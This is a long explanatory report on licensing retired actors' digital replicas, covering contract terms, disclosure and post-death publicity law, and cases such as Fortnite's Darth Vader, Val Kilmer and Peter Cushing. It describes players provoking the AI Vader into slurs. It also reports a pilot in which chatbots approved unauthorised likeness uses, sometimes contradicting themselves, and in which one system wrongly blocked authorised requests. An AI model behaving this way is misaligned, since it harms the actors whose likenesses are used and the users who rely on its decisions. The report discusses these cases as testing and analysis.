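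Buyers resist many of these terms for a practical reason. In *Clone Wars*, a talk on replicas in advertising, Murphy (2026) observes that clients often don't know what they want when a project starts, so their lawyers ask for everything. His example resembles the weak consent clause shown earlier but adds "edited or altered as Client shall determine". Murphy doubts that such clauses will work for digital replicas, and he advises advertisers to be as specific as they can and to consider an exhibit that lists every potential use. An advertiser with a long enough exhibit could satisfy the consent laws and still do almost anything, so the actor also needs a list of prohibited uses.

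### Banned subjects and products

An actor can list what the replica may never advertise or say. The list usually covers politics, gambling, alcohol, weapons, medical claims and sexual content. Specific wording helps prevent disputes. For example, "no politics" leaves it unclear whether the replica could appear in a vaccination campaign. "Nothing that supports or opposes a party, candidate, government or proposed law" settles most cases.

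SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract sets minimum protections. According to Murphy, an advertiser needs additional consent before a replica changes the performer's physical traits, appears nude or partly nude, or does something that could offend a reasonable person. That standard may not cover an actor's personal objections, such as a longtime vegetarian campaigner's objection to advertising hamburgers.

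A ban on using an actor's likeness to advertise products such as vodka costs an insurer almost nothing, because it wouldn't advertise them anyway. The ban costs much more for a company that rents the likeness to thousands of customers, because someone has to check what each customer makes with it.

Customers of Synthesia, a London company, type a script and pick an avatar, a digital presenter modelled on a real person, to read it out. In 2022, Connor Yeates, a British actor, licensed his likeness to Synthesia for three years for less than £5,000. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that videos praising Ibrahim Traoré, who had seized power in Burkina Faso in a coup, used the faces of Yeates and Mark Torres, another of the company's models. Torres learned of his video from the newspaper. Synthesia said that the customers had broken its rules, and that it had banned them and since strengthened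 its checks.

Banning a customer doesn't remove copies that are already circulating. A platform's rules are also promises that customers make to the platform, so the actor usually can't enforce them. Under a stronger licence, the platform promises the actor that no customer will use the face for a banned subject, and agrees to pay if one does. Few platforms would accept that risk for a face that costs them £1,700 a year. An actor with a reputation to protect is better off with a buyer who clears each project, as ElevenLabs says it does for Michael Caine's voice.

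Bans also fail when the people who do the work never see them. For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, researchers interviewed 20 American voice actors. One had a "No-AI" clause in a video game contract, but the developers never saw it and synthesised the actor's voice anyway. Another described an audiobook contract in which the permission to replicate the voice was in an exhibit that the publisher signed and the actor never saw. Twenty interviews can't show how common such failures are, but the first kind is easy to prevent. The actor can require the buyer to keep a one-page list of restrictions with the replica file and to make every subcontractor sign it.

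### Approving the script and the finished work

Script approval lets the actor object before the buyer has spent much, when changing a line costs little. The buyer mainly fears that the actor will cause delays or use the veto to demand more money. A deadline for the actor's response helps prevent delays. To keep the actor from using the veto to demand money, the contract can make it absolute only for a few sensitive matters, such as nudity, illness or the character's death, and require a reasonable objection to anything else.

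The actor also needs to approve the finished work, because a script doesn't show how the replica will deliver the lines. "Trust me" is harmless on paper, but a stand-in can say it with a smirk, which the audience will see on the retired actor's face. This approval is much more expensive for the buyer than script approval. In the earlier insurance example, a refusal at the end could waste the entire $400,000 that the replica added to production costs.

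Showing the actor a rough version reduces that risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the actor will object to something that wasn't apparent from the script. If the actor gives approval only at the end, the insurer's expected loss is $20,000. If the actor also sees a rough version after the insurer has spent $100,000, and catches four in five problems at that stage, the expected loss falls to $8,000. The actor gives up nothing by agreeing to the extra viewing.

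Once actors have approved an advertisement, they can hardly complain about it, and the public will reasonably treat it as their own choice. Their approval also covers only what is on the screen. An approved advertisement can still run beside a video about a massacre, so the contract should also cover where it appears.

### Live speech and the case of James Earl Jones

James Earl Jones, who voiced Darth Vader, gave the best-known permission for a voice replica, and it led to a use that no one could have approved line by line. In 2022 he agreed that Lucasfilm could recreate his voice for future uses of the character, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Replica*. He died in September 2024. On 16 May 2025 Disney and Epic Games, the publisher of *Fortnite*, announced a Vader who would talk with players and discuss strategy in Jones's voice. Epic said it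 had worked with Jones's estate.

Players soon got the character to swear and say slurs. PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic* reported that Epic had to issue a small, urgent update to stop them. The company said it had done so within half an hour, but players had already recorded clips, and an update to the game can't remove those from the internet.

Jones's family supported the project, saying in a statement Epic published with the announcement that he "always wanted fans of all ages to continue to experience" Vader. They wrote the statement for the launch, so it doesn't show what they thought of the slurs. The 2022 agreement is not public. At the time, Lucasfilm was using the replica for a scripted series, and Jones may never have considered a Vader who answers strangers.

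#### The union's charge

SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge on 19 May 2025 against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's agreement. The union objected that Llama had replaced human performers, including those who used to imitate Vader in games, without telling it or bargaining over terms. The complaint did not concern the swearing. In its statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control replicas. AP's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over use of AI* adds that the union accused Llama of failing to bargain in good faith during the previous six months. In the union's view, an estate's consent allows a company to use the voice but does not release an employer from its duties to other actors.

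No one ruled on that argument. The case record, NLRB's *Llama Productions LLC* (2025), shows that on 16 July 2025 the National Labor Relations Board approved the union's request to withdraw the charge, and that the case is closed. SAG-AFTRA's members had ratified the new games agreement earlier that month. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* suggests the two events were connected. This is plausible, because the agreement deals directly with replicas and live speech, but it is only the site's inference.

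#### What an actor can approve instead

An actor can listen to every word of a film scene because the number of words is fixed. In the hypothetical game from the section on union pay, a million players each hear 50 new lines. At five seconds a line, listening to all 50 million would take nearly eight years without a break, and the actor couldn't check any of them before players heard them because the game creates the lines during play.

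Filters help, but some failures are almost certain when a game generates 50 million lines. If 1% of those lines are replies to players trying to provoke something offensive, a filter that stops 99.9% of these 500,000 attempts still lets 500 through. A single recorded clip is enough to embarrass the actor.

Since the actor can't approve the lines, they should approve the system that produces them. They can ask to see its instructions and list of banned subjects, and have testers they trust try to make it produce unacceptable lines before release. They should also have the right to make the company suspend the voice within an hour. These measures take some staff time and may delay the launch. If the company changes the language model, it should have to repeat the tests, because the new model may respond differently to the same prompts.

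Most games could use a safer design, in which the actor approves a bank of, say, 2,000 generated lines and the software only chooses among them. At ten words a line, that is a little over two hours of speech, which the actor or an assistant can check in a day. The character will repeat itself and can't say a player's name, so publishers that want open conversation will dislike the idea.

The licence should also specify who may write for the character. In April 2026 Epic began letting people who build games inside *Fortnite* add AI characters that talk with players, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. An actor who trusts a publisher to write for the character may not want thousands of its users to do the same.

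### Limits on editing

After the actor approves the work, the buyer will still want to change it. An advertiser may need a commercial in three lengths and two screen shapes for ten countries, which makes 60 versions. Few retired actors want to review every version, so the usual compromise is to let the buyer crop, shorten, subtitle and correct colour freely, but require new approval for any change to the words, expression, apparent age, body or product.

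An advertiser can harm an actor's reputation just by shortening a line. If it trims "It covers everything except floods" to "It covers everything", the actor appears to make a false claim, even though the advertiser generated no new words. The contract should therefore forbid cuts that change a line's meaning.

A contract's limits on editing don't bind people who never signed it. In *PRAC3*, one voice actor says that someone modified a game and used AI to make pornographic scenes with an actor's voice. Another heard a television commercial on a contested political subject in what sounded like her own voice, though she had never recorded it. An actor can respond to such people only by invoking the right of publicity or using platforms' complaint procedures.

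### Labels and New York's advertising law

A label such as "AI recreation, made with the actor's permission" lets viewers know that the actor didn't give the performance but did agree to it. Adding the label costs almost nothing. Advertisers mainly worry that audiences will like the advertisement less, and the experiments with virtual influencers suggest that this worry is reasonable. Somebody can also crop out the label and repost the clip.

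New York's law on AI performers in advertisements, the first in America, probably doesn't require a label for a well-known actor's replica. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. The penalty for failing to disclose is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). The law covers a "synthetic performer", a digital creation that gives the impression of a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". Advertisers pay for a famous actor's replica because people will recognise it, so it probably falls outside this definition.

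Not all lawyers read the law this way at first. Loeb & Loeb's *NY Enacts First-of-Its-Kind AI Disclosure Law*, published the month the law was signed, described a synthetic performer as a digital replica of a human likeness. In another analysis, Loeb & Loeb noted that other New York laws use the term "digital replica" and this one doesn't, which suggests that the legislature deliberately made this law narrower. The narrower reading fits the law's definition much better.

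The definition doesn't specify who has to recognise the performer, which can produce an odd result for minor actors. Suppose an advertiser licenses the face of someone who played small parts in the 1970s. His family and old colleagues would recognise him, but hardly any viewers would. If he counts as unrecognisable, his replica needs a label even though a star's would not.

The law has other gaps. Murphy lists exceptions for audio-only advertisements, for translations of a real performance, and for advertisements for films and games that use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. The law also applies only if the advertiser actually knows that the performer is synthetic. According to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, the statute doesn't expressly let individuals sue, so enforcement probably rests with the state. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors,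 Real Penalties* reported that the law was the only one of its kind in the country when it took effect, though California had a similar bill pending.

Platforms' own rules may matter more in practice. Murphy notes that TikTok requires disclosure when AI-generated content shows realistic people, and that YouTube and Meta have comparable rules for video. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, including those of recognisable people. An actor who wants a label everywhere, with wording that mentions permission, still has to put that requirement in the contract.

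### Usage logs and takedowns

A log lists every performance by the replica, with its date, script, user and place of release. The actor can use it to find banned uses, as well as to check royalties under the audit clause described earlier. The software can record most of the log automatically, so the main drawback for the buyer is that an outsider sees unreleased campaigns. An accountant or lawyer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read the log on the actor's behalf.

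Without a log, actors learn by luck how their likeness is being used. In *PRAC3*, a man who had recorded the original male voice of a large technology company's assistant said the company had rented his voice to others. He found out from his daughter and a friend, and for a while people kept asking whether he had made a hotel advertisement in Berlin. His contract covered any technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity". A log would have helped him only if it had also covered the companies that rented his voice. The other interviewees also had no reliable way to track a file after delivering it.

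The contract needs a deadline, in hours or days, for removing a bad use after the actor finds it. If the contract only says "promptly", the two sides may argue over what that means while the clip spreads. A company can suspend a live voice within an hour and an online advertisement within a day. Television stations may need two or three days, and changing a cinema film halfway through its run is very expensive. For a film, a sensible clause requires the producer to replace the scene in the streaming version but leaves the cinema release alone, provided the actor approved it.

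Buyers often want proof of a breach before they remove work, because quick removal can make them lose a campaign in its most important week. A contract could require the buyer to remove the work at once if the actor names a banned subject or a missing approval, and require the actor to pay the buyer's losses if the complaint turns out to be baseless. The actor's liability needs a cap, since it could frighten an actor with little money.

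### Termination and damages

Termination should end the company's right to create new performances and require it to delete the replica. Buyers accept a right to terminate more readily if it covers only a few serious breaches, such as a banned use or a missed takedown, rather than any breach. An actor can also ask for a reverse morals clause, which lets the actor end the contract if the company disgraces itself.

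Murphy recommends that advertisers stagger their payments and keep a right to terminate if a replica clause proves unenforceable. An actor who agrees to this should make sure that fees for finished work stay payable even if the advertiser terminates. If most of the money is due late in the contract, the actor may hesitate to complain about a bad use of the replica early on.

A retired actor may struggle to prove that harm to their reputation caused a financial loss, because they have no acting jobs to lose. The contract can instead set the compensation in advance, for instance $100,000 for each use of the likeness on a banned subject. Courts in America and England generally enforce such clauses if the amount is a reasonable response to the likely harm, but may refuse if it looks like a punishment.

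Producers commonly ask performers to accept money as the only remedy and give up the right to an injunction, a court order that stops a release. They don't want one performer to block a film that cost $50 million. But an actor who gives up this right may be unable to enforce a takedown deadline. A fair exception would let the actor still seek an injunction against uses they never approved.

### Can software check permission?

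A company that handles thousands of requests a day will probably leave most decisions to software, so a restriction has to work as an instruction to a machine as well as a clause in a contract. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, proposes five controls for licensed likenesses, each with a test:

- **Scope:** the system blocks a request outside the permitted purpose, channel, duration or form of use.
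- **Provenance:** someone can trace the image to a recorded origin, and adding that record doesn't change the decision about permission.
- **Attribution:** the output carries information about its AI origin and the rights in it.
- **Settlement:** the record of use matches the agreed price and the payment.
- **Revocation:** the system blocks requests after the person withdraws permission.

Ren tested scope, provenance and revocation in a pilot of 1,014 runs on the standard web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi between 22 and 24 November 2026. Each system received a picture of Ren, a request from a fictional company and a written licence record. One picture was a photograph and another was an AI-generated portrait based on it.

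Most prompts included a rule that a real person's likeness needs valid authorisation for the stated purpose. With that rule, the systems allowed all 60 authorised requests in the main test and none of the 300 unauthorised ones. They blocked uses that relied on a licence for something else or on one that Ren had withdrawn.

Without the rule, Ren just asked for an advertising brief and a caption. The systems wrote them in 12 of 75 runs that lacked valid permission. ChatGPT did so in nine of the 12, each time with a warning about the licence, but a marketing team could ignore the warning and use the brief.

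The most worrying result came from a second experiment, which kept the rule but added a record of each image's origin. The record described a camera for the photograph and an AI model for the portrait.

| Licence record | Record of the image's origin | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None found | None | 0 of 29 |
| None found | Included | 5 of 30 |
| None found | Included, and naming the requester as owner of the file's copyright | 8 of 30 |
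| Refused | With or without | 0 of 60 |
| Granted | With or without | 58 of 60 |

All 13 wrong decisions involved the AI-generated portrait, which had only 15 runs in each of those two rows. Each time, the system reasoned that an AI-generated image did not show a real person, so no permission was needed. In nine of the 13 answers, it also stated that the use was not authorised. Claude was the only system that never made this mistake, though it wrongly held up two authorised requests.

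Every picture of a retired actor's replica is AI-generated, so honestly labelling it as such could make unauthorised use easier. A company's rule should explicitly cover any depiction of an identifiable person, however the image was made. Ren's sample is too small to show how often the problem occurs. It included one person's face, with two images in the second experiment, and the systems only made decisions or wrote text. Ren also has a commercial project on authorised AI use of artists' likenesses, so other researchers should repeat the test, ideally with a face the systems already know.

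#### A public register of consent

The pilot also suggests that an actor should put a refusal on record. With the rule in place, no system overrode a recorded refusal, but missing records led to errors. In May 2026, Cate Blanchett and three co-founders launched the non-profit Human Consent Foundation, originally called RSL Media, to make such records possible. According to the foundation's *Protect Human Creativity*, people who verify their identity can use its registry to mark a use as allowed, allowed with terms or prohibited, and the registry turns the choice into a signal for AI systems. The foundation's supporters include Tom Hanks, Meryl Streep and Creative Artists Agency.

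The Human Consent Registry opened in June and is free for individuals. Agents and managers can also submit entries through an approved route (The Next Web, *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*, 2026), which would help an actor who is too ill to register. At launch it was for people in the United States and the European Union (Gizmodo, *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*), so a retired actor in Britain would need to check whether they are eligible.

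Companies don't have to consult the registry. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) explains that an entry gives its owner no new right to sue, though it could serve as evidence of what the owner wanted. Several competing standards exist, and a company that checks one may miss an entry made under another. Venable also warns that powerful buyers could require actors to register broad permissions as a condition of a deal.

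For an actor with a licence to sell, the "prohibited" setting seems safer than "allowed with terms". In Ren's test without a rule, the systems wrote the advertisement in three of 15 runs when the licence covered a different purpose, and in none when the person had refused. But "prohibited" could also make a careful system block the one film the actor agreed to. An actor who licenses only their voice can mark it "allowed with terms" and prohibit everything else.

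## Who controls the likeness after the actor dies or the licence is sold?

A replica licence normally continues after the actor dies, on the terms the actor signed. For a new use, a company must get permission from whoever now holds the actor's rights. Whether any rights survive depends largely on where the actor last lived. California lets heirs control a likeness for 70 years after the actor's death, while English law gives them no general right in it. If a studio sells a replica, SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement gives union performers some protection, but other actors depend mostly on their own contracts.

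Michael Caine's agreement with ElevenLabs now raises these questions. IBTimes UK's *Michael Caine Dead at 93* (2026) reported on 1 December that he had died, according to his family. Someone acting for his estate presumably now has to approve each outside project, but it is unclear whether Caine left instructions about advertising.

### Who can give consent after a death?

Suppose the retired actor who licensed Inspector Hale for *Harbour Lights* dies in June 2027, before the producer has finished the replica's three scenes. The contract allows new replica performances until the end of that year, so the producer can complete the scenes. It can then show the film for decades, but it can't add a fourth scene or make a sequel.

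SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television agreement works similarly. Consent survives the performer's death unless the performer limited it, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use*. For a new use, the producer needs consent from the performer's authorised representative or, failing that, from the union. The union fallback helps a producer who can't find heirs, but it means a union official who never met the actor may have to decide. An actor who wants no new performances after death should say so in the consent.

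The representative after the actor dies may not be the person who made decisions during the actor's illness. Even a durable or lasting power of attorney ends at death, and authority passes to an executor or trustee. Any limits the actor wrote into it, such as a ban on advertising, also end unless the will or trust repeats them. A licence that requires "the Performer's approval" should also name who approves scripts after the actor's death. James Earl Jones had died by the time Epic introduced a talking Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, so the company dealt with his estate.

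### Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*

Val Kilmer accepted the role of Father Fintan in Coerte Voorhees's film *As Deep as the Grave* while he was alive. His children later agreed to let a digital replica of him play it.

Kilmer withdrew at the last minute because of his health, and the brothers went ahead without recasting his part, Father Fintan, according to Newsday (2026). They began shooting in New Mexico in autumn 2020, but the film spent years in post-production. They eventually decided that the story needed the character and approached Kilmer's children, Mercedes and Jack. Kilmer had died of pneumonia in April 2025, aged 65. His estate gave permission and supplied archive footage for an undisclosed fee.

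Outlaw writes that Kilmer himself approved the AI version, but the other reports don't support this. They establish that he took the part and that he used an AI company to recreate his voice after throat cancer. Manila Bulletin's *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* (2026) quotes his daughter as saying that he looked at new technologies "with optimism". This evidence makes the family's decision easier to defend, but agreeing to play a role isn't consent to an AI performance of it.

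Coerte Voorhees said in April that the replica of Val Kilmer is on screen for an hour and 17 minutes. By December he was cutting the film down from a reported four and a half hours, according to The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026). The replica would appear in more than a quarter of a film that long.

Many objections concern the performance rather than the paperwork. The A.V. Club's critic called the replica a "hollow mimic" and argued that grieving for actors includes accepting that they will make no more films. Outlaw quotes a viewer who had no interest in what a computer version of a beloved actor could do. The brothers compare the replica to an actor playing a historical figure, as Kilmer once played the singer Jim Morrison. That comparison is weak because audiences knew they were watching Kilmer act, and he made the acting choices.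 Coerte Voorhees himself claimed only that "Val Kilmer influenced this performance."

The brothers had hoped to release the film in 2026. ABC News reported on 3 December that their company, First Line Films, now expects to release it in 2027.

### Robin Williams's 25-year restriction

An actor who doesn't want relatives to face such a request can forbid it in a will or trust. The best-known example is Robin Williams, who died in August 2014. In 2015, The Hollywood Reporter described a copy of his trust that had surfaced in a court dispute between his widow and his children. Williams left his name, signature, photograph and likeness to the Windfall Foundation, a charity set up by his lawyers, and restricted commercial use of his right of publicity for 25 years after his death, until August 2039. If California's 70-year term applies, whoever holds the rights then can license them for another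 45 years.

Reports differ on how much the restriction covers. The Times reported in 2015 that the restriction had stopped Disney from making a new *Aladdin* film from Williams's unused recordings as the Genie. But Disney used old recordings of him in *Once Upon a Studio*, a 2023 short film, with the estate's agreement. Perhaps the trust allows exceptions, or perhaps it restricts the use of his identity more than recordings Disney already owned. Either way, the restriction would almost certainly cover a paid performance by a replica.

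Robin Williams's trust binds the people who hold his rights, but it can't stop strangers from making AI videos of him. In October 2025 his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her such videos. The rights holder might sue over some commercial uses, but satire and private messages are much harder to stop.

A trust generally suits instructions about the use of a likeness better than a will, because a trustee can answer requests for decades, while an executor may finish in a year or two. Leaving the rights to a charity can also reduce estate tax, the issue in the dispute over the value of Michael Jackson's likeness. A total ban, though, deprives the family of income in the years when the likeness is probably worth most. An actor could instead permit audiobooks, forbid advertising and let an independent trustee decide everything else.

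### From Dracula to digital replicas in California

Such instructions have most force where the right to control a likeness survives death. California had no such right when Bela Lugosi's widow and son sued Universal Pictures in 1966. Lugosi had starred in *Dracula* (1931), and from 1960, four years after his death, Universal licensed the character for merchandise such as toys, posters and model kits. The trial judge awarded the family $70,000 and barred Universal from selling goods with Lugosi's likeness. But in 1979 the Supreme Court of California held that a person must exploit their name and likeness during their lifetime and that heirs do not inherit the right to do so.

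The state legislature reversed that rule in the 1980s by creating a right that lasted for 50 years after death, and it extended the term to 70 years in 1999, according to Winston & Strawn's *From Dracula to Drag Race*. California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024), which contains the current text, treats the right as property that an actor can transfer by contract, trust or will. If the will doesn't mention the likeness, the right goes to whoever receives the residue, which is everything left after specific gifts. An actor who leaves "the rest of my estate" to a second husband therefore gives him the likeness too.

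If an actor has not transferred the right, the statute divides it among close relatives. People who together own more than half can license it on behalf of all the owners.

| Surviving relatives | Shares | Who can approve a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse only | 100% | The spouse |
| Spouse and one child | 50% each | Both must agree |
| Spouse and two children | 50%, 25%, 25% | The spouse and at least one child |
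| Three children | A third each | Any two |
| Siblings only | Nothing | Nobody, because the right ends |

Under California law, if an actor leaves a widow and two children, she needs at least one child's agreement to sell the likeness, and the children can't sell it without hers. A retired actor whose closest relative is a sister needs a will for her to inherit the rights. Heirs can't recover damages for uses that occur before they register their claim with California's Secretary of State. The right exists only if the likeness had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death, which may exclude some character actors.

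Until 2025, heirs had little control over new films because California law on the use of a dead person's likeness covered merchandise and advertising but exempted films and most other entertainment. AB 1836 added a separate rule for digital replicas. Anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead person in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording" without consent owes the rights holder $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater.

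The exceptions include news, satire, fleeting uses, and documentaries and biographical films that portray the dead person as himself or herself. If California law governs Kilmer's likeness, a film about his life might not need his family's consent to show a replica of him. *As Deep as the Grave* probably would need their consent, because it shows him as a priest.

The $10,000 figure is too low to deter a studio. Actual damages could be much higher, for example the $200,000 that a fair licence would have cost. But the new rule doesn't mention the film's profits, which heirs can claim from someone who uses the likeness in an advertisement. An older sentence still in the statute also limits liability to uses in products, services and advertising. A film producer might try to rely on that sentence, but a court would probably not let it cancel the new rule.

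### Why the actor's last home matters

The other two states with well-known entertainment industries have quite different terms.

| State | How long the right lasts after death | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| California | 70 years | Heirs must register to recover damages |
| New York | 40 years | The actor died on or after 29 May 2021 and was domiciled in the state |
| Tennessee | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | After the first 10 years, two years without use can end it |

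Tennessee's rule favours heirs who keep using the likeness commercially. If a Tennessee actor copied Williams's 25-year ban and nobody used the likeness commercially, the right could end after 12 years, and others could then use the likeness before the ban expired. New York's separate rule on replicas of dead performers originally let producers avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer, but the state tightened it in December 2025. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill would add a federal right lasting up to 70 years after death.

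*Deciding Who Cashes In on the Deceased Celebrity Business* (2013) explains that courts generally apply the law of the place where the person had their last permanent home (domicile). In the leading case, Princess Diana's estate sued the Franklin Mint in California over souvenirs. In 2002, a federal appeals court applied British law, which gave the estate no right of publicity.

Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles in 1962, but her executors told the tax authorities that her permanent home was in New York, which reduced the estate's California taxes. Fifty years later, a federal appeals court ruled that her successors were bound by that statement, and New York law gave them no right to control the likeness of someone who had died in 1962. Authentic Brands had reportedly paid at least $20 million for her rights the year before. The company's ability to sell licences now depends largely on trademarks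 and on licensees that prefer to have its approval.

People often move when they retire, and few think about how this affects the publicity rights their children will inherit. An actor who leaves New York for California may give them 30 more years of rights, while one who returns to England may leave them no American rights. Indiana is one exception, because it protects a personality for 100 years after death wherever the person lived. But its law applies only to uses within the state, so a British star's family couldn't rely on it for a worldwide licensing business.

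### Britain and the dispute over Peter Cushing

British heirs lack some of the legal tools that a living actor has. Data protection law covers only living people, and nobody can sue for libelling the dead. A claim for passing off may still help if the estate runs a business that trades on the actor's name. Rights in recorded performances pass to heirs and generally last 50 years from the performance or the recording's release, but it is doubtful whether these rights cover a new imitation. Film companies still ask estates for permission, so an actor's old contracts can matter after death, as they did for Peter Cushing's executors.

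Cushing played Grand Moff Tarkin in *Star Wars* (1977). In August 1993, while terminally ill, he agreed to appear in *A Heritage of Horror*, a television film by the British company Tyburn. Because he might not live to finish it, a letter allowed Tyburn to complete his performance with doubles, old footage, computer imagery and techniques not yet invented. Cushing also promised that if the film was never made, he would not let anyone else recreate him by those methods without Tyburn's consent, and that he would bind his executors to this.

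Cushing died in 1994, and Tyburn never made *A Heritage of Horror*. In 2016 his executors gave Lunak, a company producing *Rogue One* for Lucasfilm, permission to recreate him as Tarkin. Guy Henry performed the role, and digital effects gave him Cushing's face. Tyburn objected before *Rogue One* was finished. It said it had spent about £250,000 on its own film and had lost the chance to be "first out of the gate" with a film starring Cushing after his death.

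Tyburn sued in 2021, accusing the executors of breaking the 1993 promise and Cushing's former agents of inducing the breach. It settled its claims against the executors in 2022 and 2024. Its only claim against Lunak and Lucasfilm was unjust enrichment, meaning that they had gained unfairly at Tyburn's expense. Two lower-court judges thought this area of law was too unsettled to reject that claim without a trial.

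The Court of Appeal disagreed on 18 December 2025 and struck out the claim against the two film companies (Carr, Birss and Zacaroli, 2025, *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Limited & Anor v Tyburn Film Productions Limited*). To win, Tyburn had to show that something of value had passed from it to the companies. But it had only a licence to recreate Cushing in its own film and a contractual power to stop him from agreeing to other recreations. Lunak instead used rights that belonged to the estate, even if the estate had broken a promise by granting them. The UK Supreme Court refused permission to appeal on 6 May 2026, which ended Tyburn's claim against the studio (UK Supreme Court, *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd and another v Tyburn Film Productions Limited*).

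The judges suggested that the proper claim was inducing a breach of contract, which Tyburn had not brought against Lunak or Lucasfilm. Jenkins (2026) points out in *Help us UK Supreme Court, you're our only hope (for digital replicas)* that this claim is harder to make than it sounds, because Tyburn would probably have had to show that the studio knew more about the earlier promise.

The ruling doesn't settle whether British law recognises image rights. The judges mentioned "image rights" among the property that belonged to Cushing's estate, but the parties weren't arguing about whether such rights exist, so heirs can't safely treat the remark as creating them. The risk to executors is clearer, since they may have to settle with a company that holds a forgotten letter even if the producer they gave permission to wins in court.

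### When a studio sells a replica

A replica can also be sold while the actor is alive. Under SAG-AFTRA's film agreement, the studio owns a replica that it makes during an actor's job, much as it owns the footage, but it still needs the actor's consent for each new project. The same restriction applies to a company that buys the replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's 2024 bulletin, and the union promises to pursue anyone who ignores it.

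That arrangement was weak because a buyer might have signed nothing with the union. The 2026 agreement addresses this by keeping the original producer responsible after a sale unless two conditions are both met: the buyer commits in writing to follow the replica rules and accept arbitration, and the union approves the buyer's finances. The union has 21 days to respond and can't refuse unreasonably, the Association of Talent Agents reports.

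A studio might sell 400 replicas to a small effects company, which then puts one of them in a film without permission. If the union never approved the sale, the studio remains responsible and the actor can pursue it. That helps if the studio has money, but may be worth very little if it has since gone bankrupt.

The agreement also contains its first rule on storing replicas. Producers must restrict access to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access, use or copying. In 2024 the union admitted that the film agreement had no storage rule, although its deal with Replica Studios did. The new rule doesn't require producers to encrypt replicas, delete them by a set date or, as summarised, tell an actor about a theft. An actor can ask for all three in the individual contract.

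These rules may not cover many retired actors. A specialist voice or effects company is the business most likely to hold a replica made from archive material, and it may have no agreement with SAG-AFTRA. The producer who hires the company must protect replicas, but might not own the file or have any say if the company is sold.

### Bankruptcy and licences outside the union

When a company that holds a licence is sold, a non-union actor's rights depend first on the form of the sale. If the buyer acquires the company's shares, the same company still holds the licence, so a clause that forbids "assignment" may not apply. The actor is better protected if the contract also lets them end the licence when control of the company changes. Companies dislike this term because it can put off investors. A compromise is to let the actor object only to named kinds of buyer, such as gambling or pornography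 businesses.

In an American bankruptcy, a company can usually keep its valuable contracts or transfer them to a buyer, and abandon the rest. It generally can't transfer a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence without the owner's consent, and courts often treat trademark licences the same way. In 2015, a Delaware bankruptcy judge applied that principle to a casino company's licence for Donald Trump's name and likeness. The judge relied on trademark law, however, and there is little legal authority on licences that cover only a retired actor's digital replica.

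If the bankrupt company abandons the contract, the actor becomes one of its unsecured creditors. An actor owed $50,000 in royalties might receive $2,500 if those creditors get five cents in the dollar. A clause that ends the licence only because the company files for bankruptcy is often unenforceable, so it is safer for the actor to get paid in advance where possible and set a fixed end date.

State law may restrict the sale of a digital likeness file. Texas and Illinois prohibit the sale or lease of biometric information, according to *Lights, Camera, Legislation* (Miller, Trowell and Vallens, 2025). A detailed face scan or a voiceprint may well count as biometric information. A trained model is a less clear case. It stores millions of numerical settings and no separate record of the actor's measurements, so a buyer could argue that it is software and not biometric information.

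The way a company built its voice model determines how hard it is to remove an actor's voice. Some companies train a model only on one actor, and deleting that model removes the voice if nobody kept a copy. Others train one large model on thousands of voices and store a short code for each person that makes the model speak like them. Deleting an actor's code stops ordinary customers from choosing that voice, but an engineer with other recordings of the actor could make a new code in minutes. If the large model was also trained on the actor's recordings, the company would have to retrain it to be sure of removing their influence, and few companies would do that for a single licence.

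Regulators have occasionally required companies to delete models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed, in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures. An individual actor can't count on such help, particularly against a foreign buyer. The contract's deletion clause should therefore cover voice codes and copies as well as scans and models, and require the company to certify that it has deleted them.

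A safer arrangement is for the actor, a trustee or an agency to keep the replica and let each producer use it only for an approved project. If the producer never receives a permanent copy, its creditors can't sell one. Since 2023, Creative Artists Agency has offered to store its clients' scans and voice recordings. Storage costs money, though, and a producer may still need a working copy for several months.
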